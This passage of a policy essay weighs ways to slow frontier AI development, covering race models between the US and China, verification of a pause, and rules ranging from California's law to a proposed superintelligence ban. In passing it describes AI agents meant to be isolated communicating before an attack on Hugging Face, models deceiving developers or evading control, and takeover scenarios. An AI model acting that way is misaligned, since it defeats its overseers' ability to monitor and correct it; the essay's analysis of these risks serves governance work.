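A six-month lag becomes twelve months only if *u* is about 3.9, meaning the follower borrows about 80 percent of its progress. If it borrows half, the lag becomes only 8.3 months. Nobody has measured this share. Gan derived the 80 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment of twelve months, so the model is not independent evidence for that judgment.

Gan also tests whether a slowdown by the leader alone would make the world safer. With both countries at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for twelve months, works on safety and restarts as the follower draws level, the chance falls to 29 percent. But the lower figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower completes its own dangerous development anyway, the pause lowers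 the chance only from 99 to 94 percent, so the race objection is nearly right.

A badly timed slowdown can be worse than no slowdown. For a leader with no rival, the monthly risk ceiling would lower the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the world's chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most near the end, when a follower with very dangerous systems can catch up. If the leader instead slows throughout, cutting the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 to 5 percent and giving 25 percent to safety, the world's chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent and the leader stays ahead. Here too, the first country to finish has to end the danger from the other.

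The leader could gain time by making it harder for the follower to learn from its work. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Amodei's plan is aimed at both, with a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones and tighter controls on chip exports. These measures might give the United States time to slow down, but to China they look like an attempt to hold it back.

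### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

When Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, politicians in Washington answered mainly by talking about China. Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they built, but also thought it was important to stay ahead.

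Beijing also rejected the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had given it reason for suspicion by writing that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." His suspicion is understandable, but an American proposal that serves American interests can still be right about the danger.

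Leicht and Singer (2026) thought Beijing's reaction probably reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and that it might change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Later that month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

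Official Chinese writing about the danger has also become blunter. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The commentary quoted several Western experts on loss of control and said that more and more people considered the risk real, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

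On 16 November the journal itself published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. In Qing's view, no country can manage such risks alone, but unilateral export controls have damaged the trust needed for cooperation. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive work, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring.

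*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are also pressing ahead, and Zhipu, one of the leading ones, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

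Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, but said afterwards the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". The most specific result came from Bessent, who said both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments now say publicly that AI needs some limits, which makes an agreement easier to imagine than it was in September, but neither has offered to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

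### What inspectors would have to check

The parties have to define a slowdown before anyone can verify it. Leicht and Singer write that a rule might limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between running existing models and developing new ones. Inspectors would need different evidence for each limit. To check a limit on capabilities, they would have to test unreleased models, and a company could hide its best one. To check how a company divides its resources, they would need to see its internal records.

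Most proposals focus on computing power because it is a frontier laboratory's main input and the hardest to hide. People can carry ideas across borders and thieves can copy a model onto a few disks, but a large training run needs many thousands of specialized chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number sold with the number they found. The AI Futures Project proposes a verified pause in which each country would declare its chips, let inspectors count them and allow training only in data centres the inspectors had audited.

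Inspectors would need records of how a data centre used its chips as well as a count of them, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, test a model for hidden goals or train its successor. They would have to check this use without learning commercial or military secrets. Better AI methods could also let a secret project achieve more with fewer chips, so a limit that was safe when the countries signed might become too loose. Leicht and Singer say that the science of verification is nascent and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

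### Why verification gets harder with time

Even if inspectors can detect cheating, the other country needs time to respond. Gan finds that this time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more computing power, even though neither country's AI had improved.

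The payoffs in the first column of the game determine how much monitoring the countries need. Complying is worth 2.5. Cheating is worth 3.2 if nobody notices in time, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out and restarts. The chance of detection must therefore be at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors must look harder to keep the chance of detecting a violation at 32 percent, so the burden of monitoring grows. Neither country will accept a burden above 1.5, because that is how much more it gains from a mutual pause than from a race.

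| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay it. That date depends on figures Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries will never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If the two countries are equally advanced and a year's head start would be decisive, it lasts 12.4 months.

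The standard of deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated would still get away with it about two times in three. The agreement would rely on each country deciding that the gamble wasn't worthwhile. To raise the chance of detection to 90 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Gan's figures may therefore overstate how well the agreement would deter a government that enjoys taking risks.

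They may be too pessimistic in another respect. The model treats a country as having lost once its rival passes the paused frontier. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after three years would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. Being overtaken temporarily is a disaster only if the rival can use its lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the other country's data centres.

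The countries could make an agreement last longer by changing its terms. If both had to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it, a mutual pause would be safer and worth more to them. Gan estimates that the agreement could then last 25.5 months. Limiting the supply of new chips should also help. The agreement would last 18.9 months if computing power doubled every six months, but only 10.9 months if it doubled every three. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project wants would probably require much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips, or both.

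## Rules that would slow or stop AI, and the dangers each covers

Even if its rivals agree to slow down, a government has to decide what to forbid its own developers from doing. It could write rules against particular harms, limit how much risk a company may take, as estimated by experts, or limit the speed and size of AI projects regardless of the danger.

Legislators who write rules for AI face much the same choice as a legislature that wanted safe refrigerators in 1930. A law against poisonous or flammable coolants would have allowed CFCs. A panel of chemists asked to estimate the risk would also have allowed CFCs, because none of the chemists would have thought of the ozone layer. A limit on how fast factories could expand production of any new coolant would have reduced the damage, but it would also have held back harmless coolants and left more families eating spoiled food.

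### Rules and promises that already exist

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

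The law does not slow development, because a developer that publishes its plan and follows it may train new models as fast as it likes. The law also mainly covers the dangers it lists. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives them in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer's duty to report a similar attack might depend on how its lawyers interpret the condition about deception.

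Druzin and colleagues describe an earlier California bill with a wider aim, to prevent catastrophes from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A shutdown switch can work against a danger nobody has identified, if someone notices the danger in time and the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

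Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". For these models, signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, using incident reports, evidence from similar models and open-ended testing. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it before proceeding.

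The code can therefore slow development, although each company proposes its own standard for an acceptable risk. When Druzin and colleagues complained in March 2025 that the AI Act did not directly confront human extinction, loss of control was not yet on the code's list. The duty to look for risks beyond the list is probably the most direct attempt in any current rule to deal with unidentified risks. But a developer that searches honestly and finds nothing may continue at full speed, as the makers of CFCs would have done.

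The American government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments do not slow development by themselves, because a company can hire an auditor without delaying its next model. Whether the auditors could catch an unlisted danger depends on what the companies let them examine, and minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January.

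Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Such a licence would delay a model's release more than the research behind the next one. While a company waited for approval, it could use the new model internally to build a stronger one, unless the law also prevented that. The licence would also come too late for dangers that arise in testing, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

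### Amodei's three steps

In the first step of the plan in Amodei's September essay, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, for example from METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this step, and he wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.

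Evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but a limit on its speed is worth little unless someone can check whether companies obey it. Evaluators who work beside a company's researchers every day may also be the people most likely to notice a danger nobody has listed, because they see things that no test was designed to find. METR's investigators did not examine the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July until after the attack. An evaluator already inside the company might have noticed on the first day that agents meant to be isolated were communicating, but might equally have missed it because the records were so long.

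Amodei's next step would slow AI directly. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. For example, a court might treat competing companies as a cartel if they privately agreed to hold back their products. A limit on the rate of progress would apply whatever the danger was, so it would also give people more time to prepare for dangers not yet identified. But Amodei does not specify the rate in this essay, and companies that negotiate a limit among themselves are likely to choose one they can easily meet.

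His last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and each side can verify what the other does. The steps need not happen in strict order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. Without this coordination, democratic countries could go slower only as long as their lead allowed.

### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project's August proposals are more exact about what a regulator would measure. The project wrote them in less than a week and calls them tentative. It suggests that the government start with a rule that is easy to enforce and move to more precise rules as it gains experience.

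The easiest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies could still prepare data for later training runs or make existing models cheaper to run, but they could not legally train a stronger one. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until it is safe to resume training under other rules.

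One of those rules would set minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research. In the project's example, these are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the project would require companies to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, to protect their secrets, companies might avoid testing safety methods on their best systems, where the research would be most useful. The project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

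A fixed share slows AI less than it seems to. The project assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power, so the effective share would be 10 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that companies now use half their computing power for capability research, and that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. On those assumptions, research would initially go

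√(0.10/0.50) ≈ 0.45

times as fast as before. If total computing power kept doubling every six months, it would be back to its original speed after about 14 months, though still slower than it would have been without the rule. The project wants regulators to measure how capable the models are and adjust the shares.

Instead of setting minimum shares, a government could restrict which models companies use for AI research. In the project's example, a company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow recursive self-improvement, because companies would have to wait before using each new model to build another. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals to its successor. The public would probably get new models before the companies could use them for research, so outsiders could find faults first. Sceptics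 about recursive self-improvement have little reason to object, since the rule would change little if they are right. To enforce it, auditors would have to decide whether a model was doing AI research or ordinary programming, and the difference is not always obvious.

If governments can learn to enforce it well, the project's preferred rule is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the company would have to keep that risk below, for example, 1 percent a month. Unlike the other rules, this would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

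The example cap is very high, as the project admits. If three companies each used their full allowance for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 0.30,

or 30 percent. American aviation rules allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, so an aircraft that flew without stopping for a month would have less than one chance in a million. The project derived the figure from its illustrative guess that risk assessment could lower the total danger to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It adds that even 1 percent a month might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

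The regulator would average the assessors' estimates, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred, so the choice of assessors could matter more than anything the company did. If three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 percent, the average would be 1.9 percent and the company would have to slow down. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.35 percent. The assessors would also need to agree on which event they were estimating. An AI takeover that has killed a billion people is easier to define and agree on than an earlier sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off a data centre, but by then governments may no longer be able to intervene.

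The project worries that companies would pressure assessors, and that a government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains that minimum shares fix when each level of AI arrives but not how dangerous it is, while a cap fixes the danger but not the length of the delay.

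The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can replace all of a company's human programmers. In August its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether strict pacing was already a good idea. In November the project said it looked as if an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. If so, a government that has not begun testing any of these rules has very little time. The project recommends an early trial with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

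IFP, a think tank that works on innovation policy, proposes slowing AI only after a warning sign appears. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for how far they could safely go. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications. The rule would hold back little innovation if AI research turned out to be hard to automate. But the government has to choose the thresholds before the danger appears, so the rule is well suited to recursive self-improvement but poorly suited to a danger with no agreed warning sign.

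### The case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a slower path to superintelligence would still end in human extinction. Their book argues that extinction would follow if anyone built superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage and sets out the main steps of the argument. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

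Training can give a model goals that its developers did not intend, and nobody can directly read or edit those goals in the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up the model. The mismatch may appear only later, just as people, whom evolution shaped to have children, invented contraception once they were clever enough. Developers have not solved even the easier versions of this problem, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers and models still lie to users.

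A superintelligence with the wrong goals might disempower people to stop them from building a competitor. Its projects might also cause human extinction as a side effect, by using up the land, energy and materials people depend on.

Engineers usually make new technology safe by learning from failures, as aircraft designers did by studying crashes. But the hardest alignment problems may appear only when an AI is powerful enough to defeat its developers, and people would not survive that first failure. Developers would have to rely on methods tested only on weaker systems that never had a real chance to take over. Pacing gives them more time with those weaker systems, but on this view their methods would still be untested on an AI that could take over, so nobody should build one until there is a theory of AI good enough to predict what will happen.

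The case for prohibition also doesn't require certainty that AI would cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry has to take strict precautions against far smaller risks that would kill far fewer people. A prohibition would also deal with many dangers at once. If it kept everyone from building a superintelligence, governments would not need to know whether one would escape control, help a tyrant or do harm in some way that no one has imagined. Governments may also not get a clear warning in time. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that they should not wait for another "warning shot".

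This is a strong argument against building superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for banning it instead of pacing its development. The argument relies on the claim that lessons from weaker models will not carry over to a superintelligence, and the evidence on this is mixed. The benefits of Anthropic's training in ethical advice carried over to quite different situations, but those of other alignment training often have not. Whether a 10 percent risk justifies a ban also depends on how much pacing would reduce it. If two years of pacing would lower the risk from 10 percent to 1, a ban lasting decades could remove only one more percentage point, and it would prolong people's exposure to other dangers and delay any cures AI might bring. If pacing would lower the risk only to 9 percent, the case for a ban is much stronger.

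### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people could do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country, using sanctions if necessary. The coalition would ban new training runs that used more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

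The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's law. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the agreement would prohibit new training runs of even that size. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would produce dangerous abilities. A limit that is too low would block some useful models, but one that is too high might let someone build a system that nobody could stop. Suppose the world would gain 1 unit from raising the limit tenfold and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Raising it would then be worthwhile only if the chance of causing a catastrophe were below 0.1 percent, and it is hard to be that sure when abilities are unpredictable.

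Companies have trained models far above the limit of 10^24 operations for years without an existential catastrophe, which is good evidence that runs at the limit are not that dangerous with existing methods. But they could become dangerous as methods improve. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a run at the limit would after three years produce a model that now takes 27 times as much. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a few people can do research with a whiteboard. To help enforce it, Scher and colleagues propose whistleblower protections and interviews.

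They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running them at half their maximum speed, a secret project could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in about two years.

A limit on size would also stop some harmless work. EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology company, used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins. ESM3 cannot hold a conversation or plan a takeover, yet a larger successor would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo useful AI, cost companies money, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also say the political will for the plan does not exist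 yet.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to act without waiting for an international agreement. The bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence.

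*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators of the proposed ban could get up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, support the bill, but it has little chance of passing the current Republican-controlled Congress.

The definitions are the bill's main weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released three weeks before the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Many people would say the best models of 2026 already do that. News reports of the later bill give the wording as only "exceeds", which is narrower. But the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to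 help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Because a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive people, a strict prosecutor could find a precursor in almost any capable model.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems by the sponsors' own account. The bill lists the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research as a precursor, and the sponsors said when they announced it that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Any one listed trait would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even inside the company that made it. The penalties would also apply to reckless violations, not just deliberate ones.

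Schlangen's criticism is persuasive. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a ban on possessing today's best models would take away tools that people already use. People would lose much more than they would under a pause on building stronger models. The sponsors could fix this by exempting existing models, or by tying each trait to a measured level of ability so that developers could find out before training whether a model would be legal.

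However, a more precise law would cover fewer unforeseen dangers. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a regulator might be able to use this vague phrase to act against a route that nobody had predicted. Such vagueness is tolerable in a rule that lets an agency delay a project while it investigates, but not in one that an engineer could go to prison for 20 years for breaking.

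Some people who fear superintelligence also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But his *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) opposes a ban that is permanent and applies to only one country. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, but wants a more measured approach. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win some Republican support. Such a bill would be much easier to defend if it defined the term, which the present bill never does, according to Reason.

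### How the rules would deal with an unnamed danger

The dangers identified so far call for different rules. Requiring a licence to release a model works well against misuse, because regulators can test whether the model helps people make weapons before the public gets access to it. A licence is less useful against loss of control, which might happen before release. Embedded evaluators or limits on automated research are better for that. None of these rules does much to stop an aligned AI from helping its owner seize power. Whether a rule helps against a danger nobody has identified depends mainly on whether someone must recognize the danger before the rule applies.

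| Rule | What makes it apply | What it slows | What it would do about an unnamed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Training above 10^26 operations | Nothing directly | Little, if the harm is not on its list |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Development or release, if the developer finds a risk unacceptable | Makes developers look for it |
| White House accord | A company's voluntary promise | Nothing directly | Auditors might notice it |
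| Licence under the MONITOR Act | Plans to release an advanced model | Release | Stops it only if an evaluation reveals it |
| Embedded evaluators | A company's promise, or a law | Nothing directly | Gives outsiders a chance to see early signs |
| Pause with all computing power for customers | A government order | All frontier training | Postpones it if it needs a stronger model |
| Minimum computing shares | Work at the frontier | Research that makes models more capable | Gives people more time to find it |
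| Nine-month lag | Use of AI for AI research | Recursive self-improvement | Gives more time if it comes from automated research |
| Monthly risk cap | Assessed risk above the cap | Whatever the assessors think dangerous | Nothing, unless the assessors imagine it |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, or prohibited research | Large training runs and some research | Prevents it if it needs a larger or better model |
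| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, a precursor trait or advanced development | Frontier development, and perhaps the use of existing models | Prevents it if it needs superintelligence |

A regulator could adapt the risk cap to allow for unlisted dangers. Suppose assessors had to add 0.2 percentage points a month for these dangers when a new model was slightly more capable than the last, and 0.8 points when it was much more capable. Under a cap of 1 percent, a company whose known risks came to 0.4 percent could take the small step, which would bring its total to 0.6 percent, but not the large one, which would bring it to 1.2 percent. The added amounts would be guesses, and they would make the cap partly a limit on how fast AI could advance. But assessors who add nothing are also guessing, because they treat the unknown danger as zero.

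Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems support speed limits when a firm knows more than its regulator, and a speed limit can help even if nobody has described the danger. But it slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting some models, such as those that only design proteins or forecast the weather. Someone then has to judge that the exempted work is harmless, and that judgment can miss a danger, just as a list of harms can. Exemptions are safest for systems that have a narrow purpose and cannot act in the world, although a protein designer could still help someone make a toxin.

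Limits on training also do nothing about dangers from models that already exist. Thousands of weak agents might together cause harm that none could cause alone, or years of heavy use might harm people in ways that no short test would reveal. A pause that moved all computing power to serving customers could bring such harm sooner, because people would use existing models more. IFP's plan has the same drawback when it moves resources into new applications. CFCs did their damage through growing use of a product that had stopped changing. To guard against similar unforeseen harm, a government would have to limit how fast people adopted new models as well as how fast companies built them, which would hold back far more harmless work than limiting a few frontier developers.
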